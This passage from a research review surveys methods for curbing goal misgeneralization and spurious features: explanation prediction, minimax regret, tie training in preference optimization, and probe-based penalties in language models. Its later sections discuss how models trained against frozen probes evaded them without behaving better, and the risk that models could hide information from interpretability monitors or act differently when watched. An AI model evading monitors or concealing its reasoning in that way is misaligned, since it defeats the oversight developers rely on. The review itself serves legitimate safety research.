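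None of these studies measures goal misgeneralization. No published experiment seems to have penalized an agent's attribution to a marked proxy and then tested which goal the agent pursues. The best evidence that designers can influence an agent's goal comes from other methods.

### Predicting explanations

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the reward fits several goals equally well. An agent entered a room with four objects and had to choose the odd one out. In training, the correct object was unique in color, shape and texture at once. In testing, one object had a unique color, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which property it was following.

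The researchers trained some agents to predict short explanations of the task as an extra output. The environment generated these explanations automatically, describing the objects before the agent chose and explaining afterwards why it had succeeded or failed. Each agent's explanations mentioned only one property, such as shape. The explanations didn't change the reward, and the agents didn't need them during testing.

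Agents trained without explanations mostly followed color. Those trained to explain a particular property followed it more than 85% of the time, with three training runs for each property. This is strong evidence that extra supervision can select between goals that earn identical rewards. Explanations also worked for properties that share the same pixels, which a spatial mask can't separate.

The correct object was always unique in color, shape and texture, but the particular colors, shapes and textures varied between episodes, so the agent could learn that "red" and "square" refer to different properties. This variation probably matters for other tasks. In the yellow-gem maze, the goal in training was always a yellow line, so an agent could correctly predict the word "yellow" by recognizing the shape. Similarly, a CoinRun agent could predict "you reached the coin" from seeing the end wall.

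Lampinen and colleagues also found that predicting explanations worked better than receiving them as input. This suggests that the prediction task changed the features the network learned. But the loss doesn't require the policy to use those features, so the method doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn the intended goal.

### Learning from levels without rewards

Armstrong and colleagues also proposed a solution to CoinRun, an agent called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). It trained on the original levels, then explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places and no reward information, recording the first 50 time steps of each.

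The algorithm compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one corresponding to reaching the right end and the other to getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

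ACE collected the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 test levels, 16.2 percentage points more than the blind policy. The agent with ordinary training beat the blind policy by only 3.6 points. A version of ACE without the human choice, which maximized the average of the two hypothetical rewards, collected the coin in 65.4% of levels.

The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, though Armstrong and colleagues call this solving the CoinRun challenge. The comparison also favors ACE because, unlike ordinary training, it included practice on levels from after the shift. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how ACE forms its hypotheses, so it is hard to judge whether the method would work elsewhere.

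Still, the experiment shows that a little human input may be enough once a system has found the relevant alternatives. Designers only had to recognize the intended goal when they saw the two images, without having identified the end wall or the habit of moving right in advance.

### Minimax regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues change which levels the agent trains on. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible average reward on that level minus the agent's own average reward. An adversary selects levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains to reduce that regret. If the agent ignores the coin, levels with a moved coin produce high regret, so the adversary selects them more often.

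In theory, this prevents goal misgeneralization. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on each level. Its average regret is then at most ε on any mix of these levels, including the mix after a distribution shift. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound must also include the regret that no policy can avoid.

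This guarantee isn't defined in terms of any feature, so designers don't need to know the proxy goal. But they need a simulator that can produce levels where the proxy and the intended goal differ, and the reward must be correct on those levels.

The researchers tested the idea in three small grid worlds. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of training levels in which the intended and proxy goals require different behavior, from 0.001% to 10%, and compared ordinary random sampling with several adversaries.

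With random sampling, agents misgeneralized in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests until the share of revealing levels reached about 10%. In the dish maze, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze at 1%, and some succeeded with even fewer.

The practical methods still fell short of the theorem. One adversary could only replay levels that random sampling had already produced, so it couldn't help if none of them were revealing. Another could also edit levels. When the original training data had no revealing levels, it prevented misgeneralization only if its edits could create some.

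Estimating regret was another problem, because the best possible reward on a level is usually unknown. In its place, the researchers used the highest reward the agent had earned on that level. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely earned a high reward by chance when there were few chests, so the regret estimate was too low on the levels that mattered. With this estimate, the adversary that edited levels did worse than random sampling. With the true best reward, it was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested.

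### Ties between equally good answers

Tie training applies a related idea to language models. Developers often train these models on pairs of answers, with a label marking the one people prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. If better answers tend to be longer, the model can learn to favor length.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyze this with a model whose implicit reward is a weighted sum of features. When differences in reward are small, the weights θ that DPO learns satisfy

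Σθ = (2/β)μ

μ is the vector of average differences in each feature between the preferred and the rejected answer. Σ is the matrix of average products of these differences, and β is a DPO setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. A spurious feature generally gets some weight if preferred answers have more of it on average, or if differences in it correlate with differences in a core feature. More data of the same kind doesn't remove this weight, because μ and Σ stay the same.

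The proposed remedy adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. Developers label the winner at random or include each pair twice with opposite labels. If the model gives the longer answer in such a pair a reward 2 higher than the shorter one, its loss is 0.13 when the longer answer is labeled the winner and 2.13 when the shorter one is, for an average of 1.13. If the model gives both answers the same reward, the loss is 0.69 with either label. Training on ties therefore pushes the model toward rewarding both answers equally.

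This also makes tie training a kind of penalty on reliance. If m is the reward difference between two tied answers, the average loss is

½[log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + log(1 + eᵐ)] ≈ log 2 + m²/8

when m is small. An attribution penalty estimates the effect of a feature from derivatives, whereas this loss measures what happens when the feature actually changes. It would therefore catch the earlier sine function, whose gradient was zero at every training point. A tie between an answer with x = 0 and one with x = 9 would reveal the full difference of 9.

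In the simplest case, with no correlation between core and spurious features, ties multiply the spurious weight by

αλ₀/(αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²)

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, λ₀ is the average squared spurious difference in ordinary pairs, and σ² is the same average in ties. With 30% ties and σ² = 5λ₀, the spurious weight falls to 32% of its original value. The core weight stays the same because the core features don't differ within a tie.

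### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model that had to recommend one of two hotels. The better choice depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. Seven other features, including street number, building age and lobby size, were irrelevant but had a correlation strength of 0.99 with quality in training.

The researchers trained the model on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with added ties that made up 30% of the combined data. In high-contrast ties, two hotels were nearly equal in quality, but one had the best irrelevant features and the other had the worst. In low-contrast ties, the irrelevant features still followed the small difference in quality. The table shows the model's accuracy when the correlation between irrelevant features and quality stayed the same, disappeared, or reversed.

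| Training | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

High-contrast ties raised accuracy by 22.5 points when the correlation was reversed, without lowering accuracy on familiar data. The extra training data alone can't explain this, since the same number of low-contrast ties helped much less. In a separate comparison over five training runs, a 10% share of ties produced about half the gain of a 50% share.

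The model probably still used the irrelevant features to some extent. It was less accurate when these features were unrelated to quality than when they were reversed. This can happen if a weak reliance remains, because reversed features reduce the model's preference for every better hotel, perhaps without changing many choices, while random features can change its choice in close comparisons. The reversed test alone would therefore make the method look more successful than it is.

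Some ties are also more useful than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model on ordinary pairs, then choose the ties where the model most strongly prefers one of the two equal answers. With 500 such ties in a new version of the hotel task, accuracy under the reversed correlation was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. In a task where the number of emojis was the spurious feature, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

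Both papers leave open how to construct reliable ties at scale. Developers don't have to name a spurious feature as long as it varies within some of the ties, although the language-model experiments used known features. But someone has to judge that the two answers in each tie are equally good, and the same spurious feature may influence that judgment.

Suppose annotators perceive the value of an answer as c + bs, where c is its true quality, s is its length and b is their bias. Two answers look tied to them when the difference in quality is −b times the difference in length. A model with weights w_c on quality and w_s on length is indifferent between such answers when w_s = b·w_c, so its weight on length relative to quality equals the annotators' bias. Training on ties can therefore reduce the model's reliance on length to the annotators' level, but not below it.

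The hotel task involves a single choice, so it doesn't show that ties would work for an agent that acts over many steps. In the original CoinRun levels, two attempts that fail at different distances are equally worthless. Treating them as a tie would discourage a learned reward for distance, but not one for reaching the wall, because no attempt in these levels can reach the wall and miss the coin.

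### What each method has to know

The methods differ in what designers must know or have before training.

| Method | What designers must provide | Must they name the spurious feature? | Do they need cases where it separates from the core feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution penalty | Masks, or a direction inside the network | Yes | Not always |
| Predicted explanations | Descriptions of the intended feature | No | Not in the reward, but the descriptions must be distinguishable |
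| ACE | Unrewarded levels from after the shift and one human choice | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | A simulator and a correct reward on unusual levels | No | Yes |
| Tie training | Pairs of equally good answers | No | Yes |

The penalty requires the most specific knowledge of what might go wrong, but a mask can help when designers can't produce levels with moved coins. Even if the wall and the coin always appear together, a mask can mark only the wall, whereas a verbal explanation or a reward can't distinguish the two. This could help with an agent that depends on seeing the wall. To rule out an agent that just keeps moving right, designers would still need levels with the coin somewhere else.

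## Applying the penalty to large language models

Designers could mark the pixels of the wall in CoinRun, but the features that mislead a large language model often have no specific location. For example, if raters prefer flattering answers, the model can learn to flatter through its choice of words, the order of its points, or the omission of a criticism. Masking a few words would miss most of the flattery, and masking the whole answer would penalize the content as well.

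Small changes to the input are also less meaningful in text than in images. A language model converts each token, which is a word or part of a word, into a vector. Software can differentiate the output with respect to that vector, but a slightly different vector generally matches no token. This is why Ghitu and colleagues replaced whole words when they tested R4 on BERT.

Long answers raise a further problem, because a classifier has one output to differentiate and a language model has many. If a model answers a prompt x with a text y of 500 tokens, it makes 500 predictions in a row, and the log-probability of the answer is their sum:

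log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the user's stated opinion makes the model begin a 500-token answer with "Yes", and the later tokens depend on that word but hardly at all directly on the opinion. Nearly all the attribution to the opinion then comes from the first token, so a penalty averaged over tokens would be small even though the opinion determined the whole answer.

A gradient penalty would also need second derivatives, which take a lot of memory to compute in transformers. Most methods tried on language models avoid these derivatives by constraining something other than the input gradient.

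### Hiding the most influential words

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, penalize a model when hiding a few influential words changes its prediction. The name stands for divergence-based regularization, and the method has three stages:

1. The researchers train BERT in the ordinary way and use integrated gradients to find the three tokens in each training example that contribute most to the correct label.
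2. They train a small network to predict the label from those three tokens alone. The more confident this network is about an example, the higher the example's "shortcut degree", which runs from 0 to 1.
3. They train a second BERT model. With a probability equal to the shortcut degree, they replace the three tokens with a placeholder, and they penalize the difference between the predictions for the two versions of the text.

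The loss in the third stage is

cross-entropy + λ · JSD(prediction for masked text, prediction for original text)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far two sets of probabilities lie from their average. With two classes, it is 0 if masking changes nothing and about 0.10 if masking lowers the probability of one class from 90% to 50%. Because the loss compares two actual outputs, a flat gradient at the training example isn't enough to make it small.

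The table gives accuracy on three tasks, each with one test set that resembles the training data and one where a familiar shortcut fails. HANS and PAWS contain pairs of sentences that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. In the "hard mask" version, the researchers always hide the three tokens.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER, altered pairs | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
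| Ordinary | 84.5% | 62.4% | 85.6% | 63.1% | 91.0% | 33.5% |
| DBR, hard mask | 83.9% | 67.4% | 85.4% | 64.9% | 90.3% | 41.2% |
| DBR, soft mask | 84.5% | 68.6% | 86.4% | 66.4% | 90.7% | 41.8% |

Soft masking improved accuracy on all three altered test sets and lost almost none on familiar data. But its 41.8% on PAWS is still below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers, and the model evidently still relies on shared words. A method that gives less weight to easy examples reached 57.4% on PAWS, though its accuracy on familiar question pairs fell to 85.2%. Li, Tang and colleagues describe DBR as the best method on HANS, but two of the alternatives in their comparison scored 68.6% and 68.7%.

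The method's main weakness is that integrated gradients find important words, whether or not they are spurious. In the researchers' example, masking could remove "excellent" from a sentence that praises a film. In MNLI, the words most strongly tied to contradiction were "not", "no" and "never", which are a shortcut in some sentence pairs but essential in others.

The shortcut degree is meant to protect examples whose important words are core features, but it may not do this well. The small network was 97% accurate on MNLI using three words, while BERT was 84.5% accurate on new sentence pairs using the full text. Three words are unlikely to be more informative than the full text. However, the network received BERT's encodings of the words, which can carry information from the rest of the sentence, and it was tested on examples from BERT's training data. High confidence may therefore mean only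 that BERT had already fitted the example.

The largest model in these experiments was BERT-base, with about 110 million parameters. The researchers left larger models such as Llama 2 to future work.

### Separating two directions inside the model

A feature with no location in the text may still have a direction in the model's activations. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, looks for such directions with probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. At each layer, Singh averages the activations over all tokens and fits one probe for the task label and another for the shortcut. If their weight vectors are w_c and w_s, then

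CDRE = |w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖)

Correlation-dependent representational entanglement (CDRE) is 0 when the two directions are perpendicular and 1 when they lie on the same line. During training, Singh adds a penalty to the loss, with a weight of 0.1, that discourages the activations from varying together along the two directions. Singh refits the probes every 10 steps, using a separate set of examples that balances the shortcut.

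The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, each with about a billion parameters. In one task, negative film reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lowercase. In another, "Speaker 1:" preceded positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" preceded negative ones. The third task used MNLI, where sentence pairs that share many words tend to have the label "entailment". Each shortcut held in 99% of the training examples. The table gives accuracy on test data where the shortcut is absent or unrelated to the label. Just Train Twice trains a model, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong.

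| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary | With penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capital letters | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Shared words | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Shared words | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |

The penalty helped with capital letters and shared words but not with the speaker prefix. However, all four gains are exactly 10.0 points and both losses are exactly 0.2 points, which would be a remarkable coincidence across two models and several tasks. The comparison also used only one random seed, so the size of the effect needs replication. Using more training data raised Llama's accuracy about twice as much as the penalty did. When Singh trained it with only 2,000 examples instead of 10,000, its accuracy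 without the capital-letter shortcut was 49.0%, no better than guessing.

Just Train Twice had few errors to upweight, since the first Llama model misclassified only 7 of the 10,000 training examples with capital letters. A penalty does not depend on such errors. But Singh's probes need examples that separate the shortcut from the label, and designers who have such examples could instead use them to retrain the final layer.

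Singh argues that CDRE shows when a shortcut is harmful. For the speaker prefix, CDRE was below 0.01 after ordinary training, even though a probe could identify the speaker almost perfectly. But the models were using the prefix, since their accuracy was lower without it, by 14.0 points for Llama and 11.5 points for Gemma.

A model can rely on a shortcut even when CDRE is 0. For example, let a model's activations be (c, s), where c carries the core feature and s the shortcut. The probes find the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so CDRE is 0. But if the model outputs c + s, it relies on both features equally. CDRE doesn't detect this reliance because it measures whether the two features share a direction, and the final layer can add features from perpendicular directions.

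Singh also measured CDRE throughout a separate set of training runs, and the results support the same conclusion. In Llama's deeper layers, CDRE was about 0.09 to 0.15 for the speaker prefix and 0.10 to 0.15 for shared words, but accuracy without the shortcut fell by 30 points for the prefix and 15 for shared words.

The penalty also differs from the measure. If the label and the shortcut are both balanced and agree in 99% of training examples, their correlation is 0.98. Even if a model represented both perfectly, in perpendicular directions, its values along those directions would be highly correlated on these examples. It could reduce the correlation only by representing at least one of them less accurately, and the penalty does not determine which.

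### Trimming the fine-tuning update

A third approach changes the weights after training and uses no penalty. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, start from the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, ΔW = W_ft − W_base. They use singular value decomposition to write this matrix as a sum of simple components, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

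One method keeps the k strongest components of the weight change from fine-tuning, deletes the rest, and adds the result back to the original weights. If fine-tuning stores most of the task in the strong components and most of the shortcut in the weak ones, this removes the shortcut with little loss of task performance.

The method narrowed the gap between groups for every combination of three instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and four classification benchmarks. It lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the gap shrank by up to a factor of five. Neither deleting the strongest components, deleting random ones, nor training with an update of equally low rank from the start explained the effect.

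The method needs no masks, group labels or retraining, which makes it a demanding baseline for any penalty. But someone has to choose k, and choosing it by the size of the gap would require group labels. The method also can't help when fine-tuning has taught the model only the shortcut. When Sun and Troitskii tested such a case, trimming returned the model to its behavior before fine-tuning. In the original CoinRun levels, the proxy goal and the intended goal earn the same reward, so there is no obvious reason for the proxy to end up in the weaker components.

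### Penalizing a frozen probe

A penalty can also use a probe's score directly, which takes only first derivatives because the score is a simple function of the activations. But this isn't an attribution penalty. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that a probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. This difference matters for shortcuts, because a model may need to recognize flattery to avoid it. It matters less for properties that designers want to keep out of the model's own answers, such as toxicity.

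Lowering the score may leave the behavior unchanged. Suppose a model stores a property t in two places, with activations (t, t), and the probe reads only the first. Training can replace the activations with (0, t) and make the later layers use the second value. The score is then zero and the model behaves as before, although a new probe could still read t. Fel and colleagues saw a similar movement when they penalized a fixed direction in an image network.

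Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested whether this happens in a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training. They had the model reply to toxic online comments, labeled its replies with a separate toxicity classifier, and fitted probes to the average activations at layer 20. They then used the probes in two ways.

The first applied a penalty during fine-tuning on toxic comments. The loss was the usual language-modeling loss plus the probability of toxicity estimated by a frozen probe. This might help a model learn from unfiltered data without picking up its tone.

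The second used DPO. For each of 10,000 prompts, the model wrote five replies. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred answer, and the one with the highest became the rejected answer. As a baseline, the researchers used the text classifier to choose the pairs.

After training, they also fitted new probes to see whether toxicity was still detectable. The table gives the share of toxic replies and the AUC of the probes. Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic.

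| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.957 |

The fine-tuning penalty had little effect on toxicity. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts and a single training run, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies. A stronger penalty did not clearly help either. In another comparison, raising its strength from 1 to 1,000 changed the toxicity rate from 37% to 34% when the researchers cycled through ten probes, and from 36% to 38% when they averaged the probes.

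One likely reason is that the penalty acted on the activations for the training comments instead of the model's own replies. Training rewarded the model both for predicting toxic text and for producing activations that the probe scored as harmless. The easiest way to do both is to lower the probe's score without making the predicted text less toxic. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, while new probes worked about as well as before. Wehner and Fritz suggest that scores fell for toxic and harmless text alike. That would lower the penalty while preserving the order of the scores, which is all that AUC measures.

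DPO reduced toxicity more, and toxicity remained easy to detect when a probe had chosen the pairs. Wehner and Fritz propose that preference training preserves the features the probe detects because the model needs them to tell the two replies apart. But DPO's loss uses only the two texts and the preference between them, whether a probe or a text classifier made the choice. The proposal therefore does not explain why detection was worse after training with the classifier. That difference must come from which replies were chosen, or from chance.

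Unlike training with a probe penalty, DPO passes no gradient through the probe, so it does not directly optimize activations to lower the probe's score. But the researchers caution that they can't tell whether DPO removed the toxic reasoning or only the toxic words.

### Probes that follow the model

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with probes that adapt as the model changes. In each training step, the model writes answers, the probes score the activations for every token, and the training adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce

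(1/T) Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β · KL(original model ‖ current model)

T is the number of tokens, hₜ is the activation at token t, and zₖ is the score of probe k, which is positive if the probe detects harm. The first part is zero once every score is −1 or lower. The second part penalizes changes in the model's predictions on ordinary requests, which protects its general abilities.

After each training step, the researchers run the same labeled texts through the current model and adjust the adaptive probes, but not the frozen ones, to the new activations. If the model starts to represent harm along a different direction, the adaptive probes can track the change. The model's surest way to lower their scores is then to write answers that are actually harmless.

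The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B edited to remove its refusals, both of which readily complied with harmful requests. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but a standard harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every model and probe type. This is the clearest evidence from language models that training can eliminate the probe loss without changing the behavior the probe is supposed to detect. Adaptive probes substantially reduced harmfulness while keeping general abilities close to their original level.

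However, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often reinterpreted the request, as when one answered a question about explosives with a recipe for chicken fajitas, or gave answers that sounded compliant but contained nothing usable. A large share of the answers, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text. The probes indicated only what an answer should not be, and many kinds of answer besides refusals meet that condition. The same difficulty arose in CoinRun, where ruling out the wall left more than one policy that earned the reward.

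The results for honesty were better. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers, and tested whether its answers under pressure contradicted beliefs it had stated elsewhere. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with a set of 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The answers stayed coherent, and the model often challenged a false premise instead of changing the subject. These scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the training checkpoint that scored highest for honesty on the same benchmark, which had only 100 prompts.

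The target properties also remained detectable. The table gives the AUC of linear probes fitted from scratch before and after training with adaptive probes.

| Model and property | Before | After one linear probe | After 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

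In this setting, the training changed the models' behavior, but new probes could still recover harmfulness, even after training with frozen probes. The AUC values in the table come from labeled texts like those used to fit the probes, so they show that the models still distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones, not that a new probe would catch whatever harmful behavior remains.

The improvement also persisted after some attempts to undo it. When the researchers removed the internal direction behind refusals, the ordinary Llama model's harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.76, while the scores of models trained with adaptive probes changed by at most 0.07. The small change is less surprising given that these models rarely refused in the first place. The researchers caution that none of their attacks specifically targeted the probes.

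### How large the tested models are

The table lists the largest language model on which each method was tested. It includes tie training for comparison.

| Method | What it constrains | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| R4 | Gradients at marked words | BERT |
| DBR | The effect of hiding influential words | BERT-base (110 million parameters) |
| Singh's penalty | Correlation between two internal directions | Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B |
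| Penalty on a frozen probe, by Wehner and Fritz | A toxicity score | Gemma-3-1B |
| Tie training | Preferences between equally good answers | Llama-3.2-1B |
| Trimming, by Sun and Troitskii | The fine-tuning update | 7 billion parameters |
| Adaptive probes | Scores for harmfulness or dishonesty | Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B |

Of these methods, only R4 penalizes gradients at marked inputs, and it has the least evidence from large models. Even Qwen3-14B has only about 1% of the parameters of the largest open models, which have more than a trillion. The results do not show a trend across model sizes because each method was tested on different tasks. Trimming is a partial exception, since it narrowed the gap in all three models it was applied to, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

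A penalty could be more or less effective on a larger model. The model may represent the intended feature better, so abandoning the spurious one would hurt its performance less. But it also has more directions in which to encode information that a probe doesn't detect.

### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

Some researchers object to probe penalties even when they work. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that developers should never train a model on the tools they use to inspect it. The model may learn to evade the tools without behaving better, and developers could then no longer rely on those tools to detect the failure. Several studies have found that training against a detector can lead to evasion, depending on the setup.

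In this objection, interpretability serves as a test set. Developers train on a model's behavior and can then check its activations, which training has not directly shaped. If they train on the activations too and stop seeing problems, they can't easily tell whether the problems are gone or hidden.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on the technique, though not yet its use in the most advanced models. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) points out that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for good behavior. He considers it an empirical question whether activations are a worse target than outputs. He also thinks that some goals may be easier to specify internally, such as having a model act for the right reasons and not only because it knows that someone is watching. In such cases, outputs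 alone cannot distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one.

Nanda expects such methods to work best when they only have to favor one of two ways of generalizing. If a model can do well on a task only by defeating the penalty, the penalty has to be very robust. If the intended solution does equally well, a weak penalty may be enough, because training tends to find the easiest solution. Likewise, in the earlier linear example, a tiny penalty was enough when the core feature was exact but not when it was noisy.

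The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. A commenter on Nanda's post worries that companies will adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, and calls this burden inverted. Nanda replies that other researchers could easily test for concealment. He also argues that interpretability includes many tools, so if linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or other methods may still work.

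Nanda worries more about probes that developers keep refitting than about frozen ones. A frozen probe may stop working, but developers can probably fit another. Repeated refitting puts pressure on the model to become hard for any probe to read. A commenter disputes this and distinguishes three outcomes: the behavior improves, the information moves to where a new probe can find it, or it moves to where no such probe can. The commenter argues that a model that has moved the information once but kept it readable will probably do the same again.

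The experiments with adaptive probes support the commenter's view so far, because refitting improved behavior and new linear probes still worked. In the experiments with frozen probes, training defeated the original probe but a new one recovered the property, which confirms Nanda's view of frozen probes. But longer training or a larger model could produce the outcome he fears.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with Mowshowitz in rejecting the straightforward use of this training in language models, but defends the wider research program on the grounds that the human brain seems to do something similar. We can feel pleased or upset because we believe a distant friend is happy or suffering, so the brain's reward system apparently responds to internal beliefs as well as to what we see.

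The company Goodfire is more optimistic. Its plan, called *intentional design*, is to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each training example. Criticism of the company's work in this area prompted Nanda's post.

One of Nanda's arguments has become weaker since February 2026, when he wrote that it was unsettled whether interpretability was useful as a test set at all and that he did not trust any existing lie detector. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that by December Anthropic was using interpretability-based monitors in production and relying on interpretability to investigate misbehavior. It adds that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes monitoring their internal activity more important. The monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense, but developers now have more to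 lose if training makes the monitors less accurate.

### Naming what to penalize

To penalize a feature inside a language model, researchers must also specify the feature and have a way to detect it. Probes work for toxicity or instructed lying because researchers can collect labeled examples. Labeling examples of a proxy goal such as "agree with whoever is rating the answer" is harder, since in training it may produce the same answers as being helpful.

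If researchers could break a model down into understandable parts, they could search them for unsuspected proxies. Anthropic's interpretability team long worked toward such a breakdown. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now prioritizes work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

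Lindsey's team has had more success translating internal activity into text. In one such method, the natural language autoencoder (Anthropic, 2026), one language model turns an activation into a description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which encourages descriptions that capture what the activation contains. Such a description could suggest a spurious feature that designers had not thought of, but they would still have to turn it into something a penalty can act on, for example by collecting examples and fitting a probe.

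Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), is much more hopeful about finding understandable parts. Earlier researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, but Cammarata attributes much of the evidence for this to flawed network designs and weak tools. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

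Even if each neuron has only one function, several neurons may represent the same concept. If ten neurons respond to different signs of flattery, a penalty on one leaves nine that the model can use. Designers would have to find the whole group, and the model might then come to rely on other neurons during training.

A more direct solution is to build named concepts into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs whose internal representation includes such concepts. Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text with those concepts.

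A concept layer sits just before the model's output. The score for each next token is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder, so we can read off how much each concept added. At 8 billion parameters, the layer makes up 4% of the model, and the team expects this share to fall below 1% in the largest models. On average, Steerling-8B's benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In experiments across a thousandfold range of compute, the concept layer's overhead stayed small and the measures of interpretability improved.

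This design would remove one weakness of attribution penalties. Steerling-8B's last step is linear, so by Fel and colleagues' result for linear outputs, the model could not satisfy a penalty on a concept's contribution at that step just by being flat around the training examples. Designers can also suppress a concept in the finished model without retraining.

The named concepts still have to cover the proxy. They came from web pages, code, mathematics and academic prose, so they probably describe the subject and style of a text better than they describe what causes a model to give a particular answer. The model also has a channel for information that fits none of the named concepts. A penalty on "flattery" would act on the concept with that name, but the same information could still reach the output through that channel.
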